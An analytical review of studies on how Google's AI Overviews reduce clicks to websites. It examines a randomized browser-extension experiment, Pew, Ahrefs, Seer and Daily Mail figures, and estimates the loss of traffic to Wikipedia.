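At least 51% of the linked pages carried display adverts. The share was 63% for hobbies and leisure and 28% for health, where more sites may rely on subscriptions or other income. Google's search adverts appeared on 2.2% of the 7,583 results pages that had an AI Overview, and above the summary on 39 of them. Xu and colleagues see an imbalance in which publishers lose visits while Google keeps its advertising space, but they didn't measure visits or income. The 2.2% is also a poor guide to searches for insurance or running shoes, because advertisers have little reason to bid on searches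 for things like last night's basketball score.

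## What happened when AI summaries were hidden from randomly chosen users?

Google decides which searches get an AI Overview, so searches with and without one probably differ in other ways. The cleanest way to measure how many clicks a summary removes is to hide it from some people and change nothing else. Google could do this with millions of users, and Agarwal told Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that the company must have done so internally. Agarwal and Sen did it from outside Google, using a browser extension and 1,065 paid volunteers.

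The study's first draft came out in April 2026. A revision in June added the results on visit quality and types of search, and the main figures changed only slightly. The June figures still seem to be the latest, since Radsch (2026) used them in *No Cure Without Evidence* on November 20.

### How the experiment worked

Agarwal and Sen recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. According to PPC Land, 3,710 people started the screening survey. To qualify, participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, on a desktop computer. The extension also checked that, in the previous 20 days, they had visited Google at least 10 times, visited at least 25 different websites and been active on at least 10 days. These checks removed people who mostly used their computers to fill in surveys. The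 researchers also excluded 19 people who worked for Google rating search results.

The extension then randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups for two weeks in January and February 2026:

- **Summaries shown (396 people).** Google looked the same as always.
- **Summaries hidden (374 people).** The extension removed every AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap.
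- **AI Mode (295 people).** The extension sent every search to Google's conversational search.

Because users were assigned to groups at random, the first two groups should have been alike on average, including in ways that nobody measured. Agarwal and Sen found no significant differences between them in age, sex, race, trust in AI or earlier browsing. The extension also recorded when Google had tried to show a summary to someone in the hidden group, so the researchers could compare only the searches that Google had chosen for a summary in both groups.

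Over 95% of people in each of the first two groups noticed nothing different about Google or weren't sure. Sen told Radsch that only one participant guessed that the study was about AI Overviews. People who don't know what a study is testing can't easily adjust their clicking to please the researchers.

### Clicks with and without a summary

On searches that Google chose for a summary, people who saw it made about 40% fewer organic clicks than people who didn't.

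| Searches chosen for a summary | April draft | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all searches | 42% | 41% |
| Organic clicks per search, summary shown | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Organic clicks per search, summary hidden | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Fall in clicks | 38% | 39.8% |
| Zero-click searches, summary shown | 72% | 73% |
| Zero-click searches, summary hidden | 54% | 54% |

Clicks on adverts did not change. In the April draft, both groups averaged 0.02 advert clicks per search, too few to rule out a small effect.

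In the June figures, the summaries reduced clicks mainly by making people less likely to leave Google at all. With the summary hidden, 46% of searches led to at least one click, compared with 27% when it was shown. The searches that did lead to a click averaged about the same number of clicks either way, at about 1.35 with the summary hidden and 1.37 with it shown.

The clicks in the table include those on links inside the summary. Radsch puts these at about 7% of the clicks on searches with a summary, or roughly one for every 40 searches. Clicks fell by 40% even with these included.

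The searches for which Google never tried to show a summary served as a placebo test. The extension changed nothing on those pages, so the two groups should have clicked equally often. If the hidden group had happened to include people who click more, or the extension had affected people in some other way, a gap would probably have appeared here too. In the April draft, the group that normally saw summaries made 0.63 clicks per search and the hidden group made 0.66, a difference small enough to be chance. Even if it wasn't chance, subtracting it from the main result would still leave a loss of about 0.2 clicks per search.

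In the April figures, simply comparing searches with and without a summary gives nearly the same answer as the experiment. In the group that saw summaries, the rate was 0.38 for searches with a summary and 0.63 for those without, which suggests a fall of 40%. The experimental estimate was 38%. Google's choice of which searches got a summary therefore hardly distorted the comparison in this sample, though nobody could have known that without hiding the summaries from some people.

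After the two weeks, the researchers swapped the first two groups. Sen told Seufert that about 60% of participants had kept the extension. People who lost their summaries began to click more, and people who got them back began to click less, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*. This second stage is weaker evidence by itself because participants chose whether to stay, but it makes it less likely that chance differences between the groups caused the first result.

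### The effect on all searches

Most searches don't get a summary, so the overall loss is smaller than 40%. The April draft has all the figures needed to calculate it. For every 100 searches, 42 were chosen for a summary and 58 were not:

- **With summaries:** 42 × 0.38 + 58 × 0.63 = 52.5 clicks
- **Without summaries:** 42 × 0.61 + 58 × 0.63 = 62.2 clicks

AI Overviews therefore removed about 16% of all organic clicks. Agarwal and Sen's own averages for all searches give a larger fall of 19%, from 0.64 clicks per search with summaries hidden to 0.52 with them shown. The fall is larger because the hidden group also clicked slightly more on searches where Google would not have shown a summary, a difference the 16% estimate treats as chance.

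The overall loss will grow if Google shows more summaries. If they appeared on 60% of searches, with the same effect on each, the loss would be about 22%. But the added searches might be ones where a summary has less effect, such as searches for a brand's own website.

Google argues that more searching could make up for fewer clicks per search. To cancel a 16% fall, people with summaries would have to search about 18% more. In the April draft, those who stayed for the full two weeks made an average of 98 searches with summaries and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agarwal and Sen conclude that summaries don't affect how often people search, but given their standard error, the true effect could be anything from about 11% less searching to 29% more.

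Total clicks per person are more informative because they include any change in how often people searched. People with summaries made about 51 organic clicks in two weeks, 15% fewer than the 60 or so made by people without them. So any extra searching didn't make up for the lost clicks, though it might over a longer period if people learn to ask Google things they wouldn't have asked before.

### Where on the page the clicks disappeared

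In the June revision, more than 87% of AI Overviews were at the very top of the page, and these accounted for nearly all of the effect. In the April draft, users made 0.32 clicks per search when a summary appeared at the top and 0.60 when the extension hid it. For summaries lower on the page, the rates were 0.68 when shown and 0.69 when hidden.

Moving the summaries down the page might give publishers their clicks back, but the experiment didn't test this, because Google chose where each summary appeared. The searches with a lower summary seem to have been different to begin with. When the summaries were hidden, people clicked the first ordinary result on 31% of searches where the summary would have been lower down, compared with 23% where it would have been at the top. Perhaps more of the searches in the first group were for a particular site, in which case a summary would have made little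 difference anywhere on the page.

When the summary was at the top, the first ordinary result lost the most clicks, going from 0.23 to 0.12 per search. Clicks on the second result fell from 0.09 to 0.04, and clicks on the third from 0.05 to 0.02. Each result lost roughly half of its clicks or slightly more, so a high ranking didn't protect a page.

The effect was similar for men and women and across racial groups. It was larger for people over 37, who lost about 0.32 clicks per search compared with 0.18 for younger people, and for people who said they were comfortable using AI tools (0.28 compared with 0.15). These two differences come from the April draft and are barely statistically significant, and the researchers tested five characteristics.

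### Informational searches

In the June revision, 71% of searches were informational (the user wanted to learn something), 18% were navigational (the user wanted a particular site), and 12% were transactional (the user wanted to buy or do something). Informational searches with a summary lost 0.26 clicks each, while the other two types showed no clear change.

The lack of a clear change is weak evidence that summaries don't affect navigational and transactional searches. Google chose 53% of informational searches for a summary, but only 15% of navigational and 6% of transactional ones. Based on the shares above, that is only about 1,800 navigational and 500 transactional searches chosen for a summary across both groups. A moderate effect could easily go unnoticed in samples that small.

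This breakdown also doesn't separate quick factual searches from those that lead to long reading, because "when is the next full moon" and "why does the moon have phases" are both informational. The average loss of 0.26 clicks could be about the same for both kinds of search, or fact lookups could have lost nearly all their clicks and explanations very few.

The average loss is some evidence against the most extreme version of the split, in which summaries reduce clicks on fact lookups but not on requests for explanation. If both kinds of search would get 0.6 clicks without a summary, and half of the informational searches with a summary were lookups, each lookup would have to lose 0.52 clicks, or 87%. If three-quarters were lookups, the loss would be a more believable 58%. So requests for explanation can have lost no clicks only if lookups were a large majority of these searches or if summaries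 eliminated almost all clicks on lookups. Agarwal and Sen haven't published the share of searches that were lookups.

### Were the lost visits brief?

Google says that AI Overviews mostly remove visits in which someone sees a fact and goes straight back. Agarwal and Sen tested this by tracking what people did after they clicked through to a website. They measured whether the person returned to the results page with the back button, whether the visit ended within ten seconds without further interaction, and how long the person spent on the page.

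None of these differed significantly between the groups. Search Engine Journal reports that in both groups about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to Google, and about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds. Agarwal and Sen conclude that this is "at odds with the view that AIOs primarily eliminate low-engagement website visits". (AIOs are AI Overviews.)

The researchers could only compare the average visit in each group, because nobody can tell which clicks in the hidden group would not have happened if the person had seen a summary. The extra clicks are about 40% of the hidden group's total (0.25 out of 0.62), so the other 60% dilute any difference between the averages.

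Suppose 18% of the visits that people make even with a summary are brief. If half of the extra visits they make when it is hidden were brief, the hidden group's overall share would be 31%, a difference that would be hard to miss. But if 25% of the extra visits were brief, the overall share would be only 21%. That three-point gap might not reach statistical significance, because one person's visits tend to resemble each other and each group had fewer than 400 people. So the lack of a difference makes it unlikely that the visits lost to summaries were mostly brief, but they could have been brief somewhat more often than the rest.

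Counting the visits gives a firmer answer than comparing averages. The June figures imply roughly the following for every 100 searches chosen for a summary:

| Per 100 searches | Summary hidden | Summary shown | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits under ten seconds | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Longer visits | 51 | 30 | 21 |
| All visits | 62 | 37 | 25 |

The split in the last column assumes that both groups had the same share of brief visits, which may not be exactly true. But people whose summaries were hidden made only about 11 brief visits per 100 searches. Even if the summaries had removed all 11, the other 14 of the 25 lost visits would have lasted longer than ten seconds, so most of the lost visits were not bounces by this definition.

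A visit of more than ten seconds can still be a quick factual lookup. Somebody who opens an article to find an actor's age may have to close a cookie notice and scroll past two adverts, which can easily take half a minute. The ten-second measure counts this as a longer visit, although a summary can replace it. Clicking back to Google isn't a reliable sign of a quick lookup either, since people also go back to find another article after reading one properly.

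Time on the page is the best of the three measures for detecting lost fact lookups. Suppose that without summaries, 100 searches lead to 12 five-minute reads and 50 half-minute visits, and that the summaries remove 25 of the half-minute visits and none of the reads. The average visit would lengthen from 82 seconds to 118, a rise of 43%. We'd expect a change like this if Google's account were right, but Agarwal and Sen found no significant change. However, the measure is noisy, because a few people who leave a tab open can shift the average. A count of five-minute visits with and without summaries would be more convincing and would directly test Reid's claim about the five-minute reader.

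In January 2026, before collecting any data for *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) registered two measures of visit quality, with time on the clicked page as a main outcome and bounces as a secondary one. This makes it less likely that they tried many measures and reported the convenient ones. They recruited fewer than the 1,500 or so participants they had planned for. That hardly matters for the main result, since they had estimated that 125 people per group would be enough to detect a five-percentage-point change in clicks. It matters more for visit quality, where the differences worth detecting could be small.

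Sen suggested to Seufert that Google may be measuring something else. It has far more data, and it may be looking at particular groups of users or at whether people go on to buy things, which the extension couldn't observe. Google has also said that clicks from links inside AI Overviews are of higher quality, but these clicks were too small a share of the total in the experiment to compare reliably on their own. Google doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the experiment, and Search Engine Journal noted in its report on the revision that Reid had released no data to support the claim about bounces.

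### Did people miss the summaries?

After the two weeks, participants with and without AI Overviews gave Google almost identical average ratings for overall satisfaction, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find, all around 4 on a five-point scale. If the summaries saved people a lot of effort, those who lost them should have rated Google lower. Agarwal and Sen had already paid everyone before collecting the ratings and had told them that their answers wouldn't affect the payment.

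The researchers conclude that AI Overviews take visits from publishers without measurably improving search for users. Agarwal was more cautious in the interview with Seufert, saying that a summary might make each search slightly more convenient in a way that people don't remember two weeks later. He thinks people read a summary when one appears and are equally happy with the links when it doesn't.

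The survey probably can't detect the most important benefit of summaries for fact lookups, which is speed. Someone who gets the date of the full moon in two seconds instead of 20 would probably give Google four out of five either way. The survey also didn't check whether people got correct answers. It does show that summaries weren't meeting a need that ordinary results had left badly unmet, because people would otherwise have noticed their absence.

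### The AI Mode group

People in the AI Mode group clicked even less. In the June revision, they made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.53 across all searches in the group that used Google as usual. In the April draft, 70% of the AI Mode group's searches ended without a click to an outside website, compared with 60% for the group that used Google as usual.

They also disliked it, rating it 1.14 points lower for overall satisfaction, 1.15 lower for information quality and 0.87 lower for ease of finding information. Many removed the extension or installed another one that forces Google to show a page of plain links. The researchers counted both as dropping out and treated this group's results as exploratory.

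The dropouts make the 0.36 hard to interpret. People who wanted links were presumably the most likely to leave, which would make AI Mode seem to reduce clicks more than it does. But the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search, however many questions the person asked, which raises the number of clicks per search. It isn't clear which effect is larger. The low ratings are easier to explain, because the extension sent every search to AI Mode, even when someone just wanted to get to their bank's website. People who choose AI Mode for a complicated question may like it much better.

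### Phones, habits and a changing page

All participants used desktop computers, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of summaries on phones. Radsch expects the losses to be worse there because a summary fills more of the screen. People may also use phones more for quick facts, as the Google researchers' study of abandoned searches from 2008 suggests. If both are true, publishers could lose more traffic on phones, but a larger share of the loss could come from quick factual searches, which needn't worry publishers of in-depth articles.

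The participants also took surveys for money and were willing to let researchers record their browsing. They may be more comfortable with technology than most people, and AI summaries reduced clicks more among participants who were more comfortable with AI. The summaries could therefore reduce clicks somewhat less for the average American desktop user than the experiment suggests.

Two weeks is long enough to see the immediate effect of a summary but too short to see habits change. Sen told Seufert that the effect could weaken if people learn to scroll past the summaries, as they do with adverts, or grow if they get used to AI answers and move on to AI Mode, where they click less.

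The extension removed the summary without changing the rest of the page. If Google itself withdrew AI Overviews, it might bring back featured snippets for some of the same searches, and these answer simple questions too. Publishers might therefore recover fewer clicks from a real withdrawal than they did when the extension hid the summaries, especially on fact lookups.

Finally, the search page has changed since February. In August, after the experiment had ended, Google began showing some AI Overviews already expanded. *The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP* (2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that Google's research found users consider Search more helpful that way. (SERP stands for "search engine results page".) Google did not release the research. An expanded summary immediately shows more of the answer, so it would probably reduce clicks further, but nobody has yet repeated the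 experiment with the new design.

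## Why do other studies put the loss of clicks so far apart?

Published estimates of the clicks lost to AI Overviews run from about a third to almost 90%. Researchers counted different clicks and compared different searches, which probably explains more of the spread than differences in people's behaviour do. Only Agarwal and Sen hid summaries from randomly chosen people, and they put the loss at nearly 40%. When the other estimates are made more comparable, most fall between a third and 60% for searches where a summary appears. The loss across all searches is much smaller.

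### What people did after a search

Pew Research Center collected browsing records from 900 American adults for March 2025. The records contain 68,879 different Google searches, and 12,593 of these produced a summary when the researchers reran them in April. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one.

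Pew's figures drop from 15% to 8%, a fall of 47%. Publishers also get the clicks on links inside the summary, and including those makes the fall 40%, about the same as in the experiment. The close match is partly luck, because Pew published whole percentages, and the fall in the unrounded figures could be anywhere from 31% to 48%.

Far fewer searches led to a click in Pew's study than in the experiment, probably partly because of how Pew identified clicks. Pew counted a click only if the next address a person visited matched a link it had collected in April, and it had at most three links from each summary. Google's links change often, so Pew must have mistaken some real clicks for visits to unrelated sites. If this happened more on pages with a summary, comparing them with other pages exaggerates the loss of clicks.

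People stopped browsing after 26% of visits to search results pages with a summary and 16% of visits to those without one. Many of the people who stopped had presumably read what they needed. But summaries appear mostly when people search for the answer to a question, and someone with a single question may be more likely to stop after that search even without a summary.

In a statement printed in Search Engine Journal's *Validity Of Pew Research On Google AI Search Results Challenged*, Google objected that the Pew study used a "skewed queryset that is not representative of Search traffic". Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic* points out that Google didn't say how the queries were skewed.

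Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* used real searches by members of a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits from a list of nearly all American home addresses. The researchers weighted the data to match the adult population. The participants had all agreed to let an app track them, so their searches are unlikely to be perfectly representative. But this could explain most of the gap only if people who allow tracking search for very different things from everyone else, or react very differently to summaries.

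Search Engine Journal adds two weak objections of its own. It says the sample is a tiny share of all Google searches, but a sample's precision depends on its size, not its share of the total. Even if similarity among each person's searches cut the effective sample size to a tenth, the margin of error on the seven-point gap would be under two points. It also says Google may have shown a summary for a search in March but not in April, or the reverse. Random mismatches of this kind would mix the two groups and make the gap look smaller.

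Google also said it had not seen significant drops in total traffic to websites, which is compatible with Pew's result. Only 18% of the searches Pew studied had a summary, so losing 40% of the clicks on those would mean losing about 7% across all searches, and growth in searching could offset that loss.

The more serious problem is that Google chose which searches got a summary. Most searches for a particular website end in a click, and few get a summary, so comparing searches with and without summaries may exaggerate the loss. But Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* notes that some pages without a summary have featured snippets or other answer boxes, which also discourage clicks. Pew's Aaron Smith told the BBC that the findings were "broadly consistent" with those of web analytics firms, according to Pixel Envy's *That Pew Report Is Sure Looking Like a Foundational Text,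 Unfortunately*. Those firms couldn't choose which searches got a summary either, so their agreement adds little evidence.

### The click-through rate a page would have had

Another approach is to look at the same searches before summaries existed. Ryan Law of Ahrefs did this in two studies, using click data from Search Console. *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 34.5%* compares March 2024 with March 2025, and *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* (2026) compares December 2023 with December 2025. Each study covers 150,000 keywords (search phrases) with a summary and 150,000 informational ones without. The click rates are for the top-ranked page on desktop computers.

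| | March 2024 to March 2025 | December 2023 to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords with a summary | 7.3% to 2.6% | 7.3% to 1.6% |
| Keywords without a summary | 5.6% to 3.1% | 7.6% to 3.9% |
| Expected rate if there were no summaries | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Estimated loss | 34.5% | 58% |

In the first study, click-through also fell on keywords without a summary, from 5.6% to 3.1%, so summaries don't account for the whole drop from 7.3% to 2.6% on keywords with one. Law assumed that, without summaries, both groups would have kept the same share of their earlier rate, about 55%. That gives an expected rate of 4.0% for the keywords with a summary, and the actual 2.6% is about 35% lower.

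The increase from 34.5% to 58% may exaggerate how much the loss of clicks grew. If both sets of keywords would have lost the same number of percentage points, rather than the same proportion, the expected rates become 4.8% and 3.6%, and the losses 46% and 56%. We can't tell from the data which assumption is right, but the 58% is more dependable because the choice matters much less in the second study, where both sets of keywords started at nearly the same rate.

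Law's calculation implies that of every 100 clicks a top-ranked page earned in December 2023, about 49 would have disappeared by December 2025 even without summaries. Summaries removed roughly another 30, leaving about 21. Law, however, writes that Google now "keeps" 58 of every 100 clicks such a page could once earn.

The 58% also applies only to the page in first place. The loss was 51% for second place, 33% for fifth and 19% for tenth. The headline of Ahrefs' *New Research*, a press release about the study, applies the first-place figure to "websites" in general. In the experiment, the first ordinary result lost about half its clicks, so the two studies differ by only about ten percentage points for first place.

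Search Console didn't yet separate links inside summaries from ordinary results. If it treated every link in a summary at the top of the page as ranked first, a few clicks would be spread over several "first-place" pages, and the average click rate for first place would fall by more than the rate for the top ordinary result did.

Ahrefs sells search marketing tools, and both articles advertise one that shows customers where summaries appear. The company has a commercial reason to publicise a large loss of clicks, although Law gives enough of the calculation for anyone to check it.

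The same adjustment shrinks a well-known figure from Seer Interactive, a marketing agency. Seer Interactive (2025) followed 3,119 informational search terms for 42 clients. On terms that had a summary in September 2025, click-through had fallen by 61% since June 2024, from 1.76% to 0.61%. (Those two rates actually give a fall of 65%. A starting rate of 1.56% would fit both the 61% and the gap that Seer reports between the two groups of terms, so the 1.76% may be a typing error.)

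The click-through rate for terms without a summary fell by 41% over the same period, from 2.74% to 1.62%. Adjusting for this as Law did leaves a loss of 34% with the lower starting rate, or 41% with the higher one. Some of the terms may already have had a summary in June 2024, which would make the true loss larger. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Continue To Drive CTR Downwards* adds that a change to Google's setting for showing 100 results at once may have affected the data.

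### Did the easy questions leave?

Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) covers a much larger sample, 5.47 million queries for 53 brands. The click-through rate on queries with a summary fell from 3.2% in January 2025 to 1.3% in December, then recovered to 2.4% by February 2026. The agency had predicted a further decline, and it warns against forecasting growth from two months of data. Its earlier study used different searches, so the two studies can't be combined into one trend.

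Click-through on informational queries without a summary rose from 2.93% to 3.97% during 2025. Seer's best guess is that summaries came to cover the easy questions, so the queries still without one were those where people want to click. If so, the rise would be useful evidence for a split between quick facts and longer reading.

The average click-through rate for searches without a summary can rise even if nobody changes how they click. For example, if 50 lookups have a rate of 2% and 50 other searches have a rate of 4%, the average is 3%. If Google then puts summaries on 40 of the lookups, the average for the remaining 60 searches is 3.7%.

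But the loss of easy queries can't explain the rise in Seer's average for queries without summaries, because no queries left that group. The agency labelled each query once, from its most recent check of the results page, and used that label for every month. It also kept only queries with complete data for 2025.

But the people typing the queries may have changed. If people who wanted a quick answer started asking a chatbot or typing longer questions, those still using the old queries would be more likely to click. Some queries may also have had a summary early in 2025 and lost it before the agency checked. Two clients, Salomon and MongoDB, supplied 35% of the impressions, but excluding them only lowers the rise from 36% to 31%.

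The agency's earlier study is a good reason not to rely much on any of these explanations. Between February and September 2025, click-through on informational searches without a summary fell from 3.14% to 1.62% in Seer's smaller set but rose slightly in the larger set, from 3.23% to 3.40%. An agency's clients aren't a random sample of websites, and choosing a different set of their searches reversed the trend.

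The update also includes a real case in which the click-through rate halved without any loss of visits. Between September and October 2025, impressions for brands linked in the summary rose from 15.8 million to 33.1 million while their clicks stayed at about 400,000, so the rate fell from 2.52% to 1.21%. Clicks then fell by a quarter in November.

Over the year, brands with a link in the summary got 120% more clicks per impression than brands without one, but 38% fewer than on searches with no summary. The 120% figure depends heavily on one client, which had 47% of the impressions for brands without a link. Excluding that client reduces it to about 29%.

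### A large loss on a small share of searches

The highest figures come from the Daily Mail, whose own estimates vary widely. Tobitt's *Google AI Overviews leads to dramatic reduction in clickthroughs for Mail Online* reports that the Mail examined 5,000 of its keywords in spring 2025. Carly Steven, who runs the Mail's search strategy, said click-through was 56.1% lower on desktop and 48.2% lower on phones when a summary appeared. By October, Steven put the loss at 80% to 90%, according to Digiday's *Daily Mail says Google AI Overviews have killed click-throughs*.

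DMG Media, which owns the Mail, gave detailed figures for a drop of this size in *Proposed decision on the CMA’s strategic market status investigation*, its 2025 submission to Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). On desktop, the Mail's click-through rate was 25.23% when it ranked in the top ten and there was no summary. With a summary and a visible link to the Mail, the rate was 2.79%, 89% lower.

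The two rates are probably for very different searches. In May, Steven said that the Mail got about 13% of desktop clicks when it ranked first and there was no summary. Pages anywhere in the top ten should do worse than pages in first place, yet DMG's rate for them, 25.23%, is nearly twice as high. More than 60% of the Mail's search visits come from people who include its name in the search, and most of them already mean to visit it. If DMG's rate includes those searches, they could account for much of the difference.

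Other data about the same site suggest a smaller loss. Tobitt reports Similarweb figures for the 100 keywords that brought the Mail the most traffic in May 2025. When a summary appeared, 68.8% of searches ended without a click, compared with 54.9% of all searches for those keywords, so clicks were about 31% less common. *AI Overviews cutting publisher clickthrough rates by 50%, new report finds* (Brooker, 2025) describes research by Authoritas, the search-software firm that supplied DMG's data, which put the loss for British publishers at almost 50% per query. The Authoritas research was part of a legal complaint against Google, and DMG was asking the regulator to make Google pay for content.

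Steven's most dramatic example was the search "Noor Alfallah news", on which the Mail ranked first. About 18,000 American searches brought it 6,000 clicks, but clicks fell to 100 after a summary appeared. However, DMG says summaries often replace Google's carousel of headlines once a story stops trending, typically after six to nine hours. So at about the time the summary appeared, the Mail may also have lost its place in the carousel, and the public may have lost much of its interest in the story.

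DMG also compared visits to its top 100 articles with a summary and its top 100 without. Visitors to the first group spent less time on the site and bounced more often. Google says the opposite about the visits that remain. But the two groups contained different articles, so their readers might have behaved differently even without summaries.

Steven told Digiday's conference that the Mail had lost only a "very, very low single-digit" percentage of its traffic to summaries. A rough calculation shows how the loss could be this small despite the fall in click-through. DMG found summaries on nearly 14% of the British keywords it tracked. If those keywords would otherwise have brought in 14% of the Mail's search visits, and summaries removed 85% of those, the site would lose about 12% of its search visits. More than 60% of all its visits are direct, so search supplies less than 40%, and the total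 loss would be under 5%. Summaries also tend not to cover the breaking news that the Mail depends on.

### Searches that end without a click

SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) covers all searches, with or without an AI summary. From January to April 2026, 68.01% of American Google searches ended without a click, up from 60.45% in 2024. The share was already about 45% in 2016, so the 2026 figure doesn't mean that publishers lost 68% of their visits.

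SparkToro counts clicks on adverts and on Google's own sites, such as YouTube and Maps. If it counted only clicks to outside websites, the zero-click share would be higher. Search Engine Roundtable reports 276 clicks to the open web for every 1,000 searches.

SparkToro says the growth of AI Overviews almost certainly drove the rise since 2024. In the experiment, summaries added about 19 percentage points to the zero-click share of searches on which they appeared, which allows a rough check. If summaries appear on 20% of searches, SparkToro's minimum, they would add about four points overall, or half of the rise. If they appear on 42%, as in the experiment, they would add about eight points and explain all of it.

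The size of the rise in searches without a click is uncertain, partly because the 2024 data came from Datos and the 2026 data from Similarweb, which cover different users and devices. SparkToro also reports that searches with a click fell by 9.5 points, which should equal the rise in searches without one, but that rise was about 7.6 points.

People were also 7.2 points more likely to follow one search with another. If someone rewords a search and then clicks, the first search counts as zero-click even though a publisher got a visit. Chatbots are another influence, because people who adopt them search less, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. That could also change the mix of searches that Google still gets. Only 0.34% of searches led to AI Mode, so it had little to do with the rise.

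SparkToro sells an audience-research tool and is promoting a book called *Zero Click Marketing*, so it also benefits from the idea that clicks are disappearing.

### The estimates side by side

| Study | Searches covered | Unit measured | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | With a summary | Visits to a results page that led to a click | Searches without a summary | 40% lower, or 47% for ordinary results alone | Different kinds of search in each group |
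| Law, first study | With a summary | Click-through rate of the top-ranked page | Expected rate, based on the year before | 34.5% lower | Depends on how the expected rate is calculated |
| Law, second study | With a summary | Click-through rate of the top-ranked page | Expected rate, based on two years before | 58% lower | Lower-ranked pages lost less |
| Seer Interactive, to September 2025 | With a summary | Click-through rate for 42 clients | Same terms in June 2024 | 61% lower, or 34% to 41% after adjustment | One agency's clients |
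| Seer Interactive, to February 2026 | With a summary | Click-through rate for 53 brands | Same queries in January 2025 | 3.2% to 2.4%, after a low of 1.3% | Checked for summaries only once |
| DMG Media | With a summary | Daily Mail's click-through rate | Its searches without a summary | 89% lower on desktop | Probably very different searches |
| Pew Research Center, calculated from its figures | All | Visits to a results page that led to a click | Same searches if none had a summary | About 7% lower | Same as for its other figure |
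| SparkToro | All | Searches without a click | 2024, with different users | 60% to 68% | Mixes many causes |

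## Has Wikipedia lost visits?

AI Overviews have probably cost the English edition of Wikipedia about 5% of its visits from search engines. This estimate comes from the October 2026 version of a study by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan of the University of Washington. The first version, from February, reported a fall of about 15% in page views, but there are good reasons to prefer the later figure.

AI summaries could reduce visits to Wikipedia, because many people open it for a single fact, which a summary can give them on the results page. But summaries also link to Wikipedia more than to most sites, so if any site gets readers from those links, Wikipedia should. Pew Research Center found that Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit were the most common sources in both AI summaries and ordinary results. Together they had 15% of the links in summaries and 17% of those in ordinary results, according to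 Fortune (2025), so summaries didn't make the three sites more prominent.

Wikipedia is also unusually easy to study. It gets more than 130 billion page views a year, industry estimates put search at 70% to 80% of its incoming traffic, and anyone can download the traffic figures for each article.

### The same articles in different languages

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared the change in traffic to English Wikipedia articles with the change for the same articles in languages such as Japanese and German. Many readers of English Wikipedia are in the United States, where AI Overviews launched first, while readers of the other editions are mostly in countries that got them later. This method, called difference-in-differences, helps separate the effect of AI Overviews from other changes in 2024, which a simple before-and-after comparison would not do.

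Suppose the English article about the Moon goes from 1,000 visits a month to 900, while the German one goes from 1,000 to 950. The German article lost 50 visits for reasons other than AI Overviews, and the English one would presumably have lost 50 for the same reasons. The other 50 visits the English article lost are the estimated effect of the summaries. This estimate is right only if visits to both articles would have changed by the same amount without summaries, which nobody can observe directly.

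| | February 2026 version | October 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Daily page views, however the reader arrived | Monthly visits from search engines |
| Comparison languages | Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, pooled | German and French, separately |
| Size | 52,262 English articles and their counterparts | About half a million article pairs in each comparison |
| Period before the rollout | Almost five months | Five months |
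| Main result | About 15% lower | 5.45% lower against German, 4.82% against French |
| Result against Japanese alone | Not reported | 16.53% lower |
| Results by topic | Yes | No |

### Why the February estimate is too high

A summary on Google's results page can take away visits from search, so those visits are a better measure than page views. Page views also count views by people who follow a link from another Wikipedia article or open a bookmark.

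More seriously, the February version compared articles with very different numbers of readers. Before Google began testing AI Overviews on some American searches in March 2024, the average English article in the study had 1,458 views a day, and the average article in the other languages had about 153. Over the next five months, the English articles lost an average of 242 views a day and the others lost about 21. The main model subtracts the second loss from the first, which leaves about 221 views, or 15% of the earlier English average.

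But the 21 views that the other articles lost were 13.5% of their readership, and AI Overviews had not yet reached those countries. If the English articles had also fallen by 13.5%, they would have lost 197 views a day without any summaries. That would leave only about 45 of the 242 lost views to explain, a loss of about 3.5%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan got the same 3.5% when they ran a proportional model as a check. With a third model, which gives popular articles more weight, they estimated a loss of 8.1%.

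The researchers preferred to subtract a number of views in their main model, rather than a percentage, because a publisher's advertising income depends on how many views it gets. That is a sensible reason to report the loss in views, but it doesn't make it likely that a seasonal dip would take the same number of readers from an English article as from a Hindi one when the English article has 12 times as many. Across all the English articles in the study, the main model implies 11.5 million lost views a day, and the proportional model implies about 2.3 million.

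The comparison languages also differed widely from one another. Average page views fell by 9% in Japanese, 10% in Portuguese, 27% in Indonesian and 38% in Hindi. They fell by 17% in English, so whether English did worse in proportional terms depends on which language it is compared with.

The timing is also suspicious. The study counts from March 22, when Google was showing summaries on only a subset of American searches. Most people couldn't have seen them regularly until the full launch on May 15. When Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan left out the test period, the estimated loss was about 17%. Together, the two estimates imply that English articles were already down by about 12% during the test, a drop that such a limited test is very unlikely to have caused.

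Some of the fall may come from how the articles were chosen. An article qualified if it had been among the 1,000 most viewed in one of the five languages on at least one day between July 2023 and March 21, 2024. Many articles make that list because of a new film, a big match or a death, then lose readers as interest fades. If the event mattered mostly to English speakers, views of the English article would fall furthest. The October comparisons cover roughly ten times as many English articles, so most of them can't have been recent hits.

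### How a 5% fall fits with a 40% loss of clicks

A 5% loss is compatible with the nearly 40% loss that Agarwal and Sen measured on searches with a summary, because most visits to English Wikipedia in the study couldn't have been affected.

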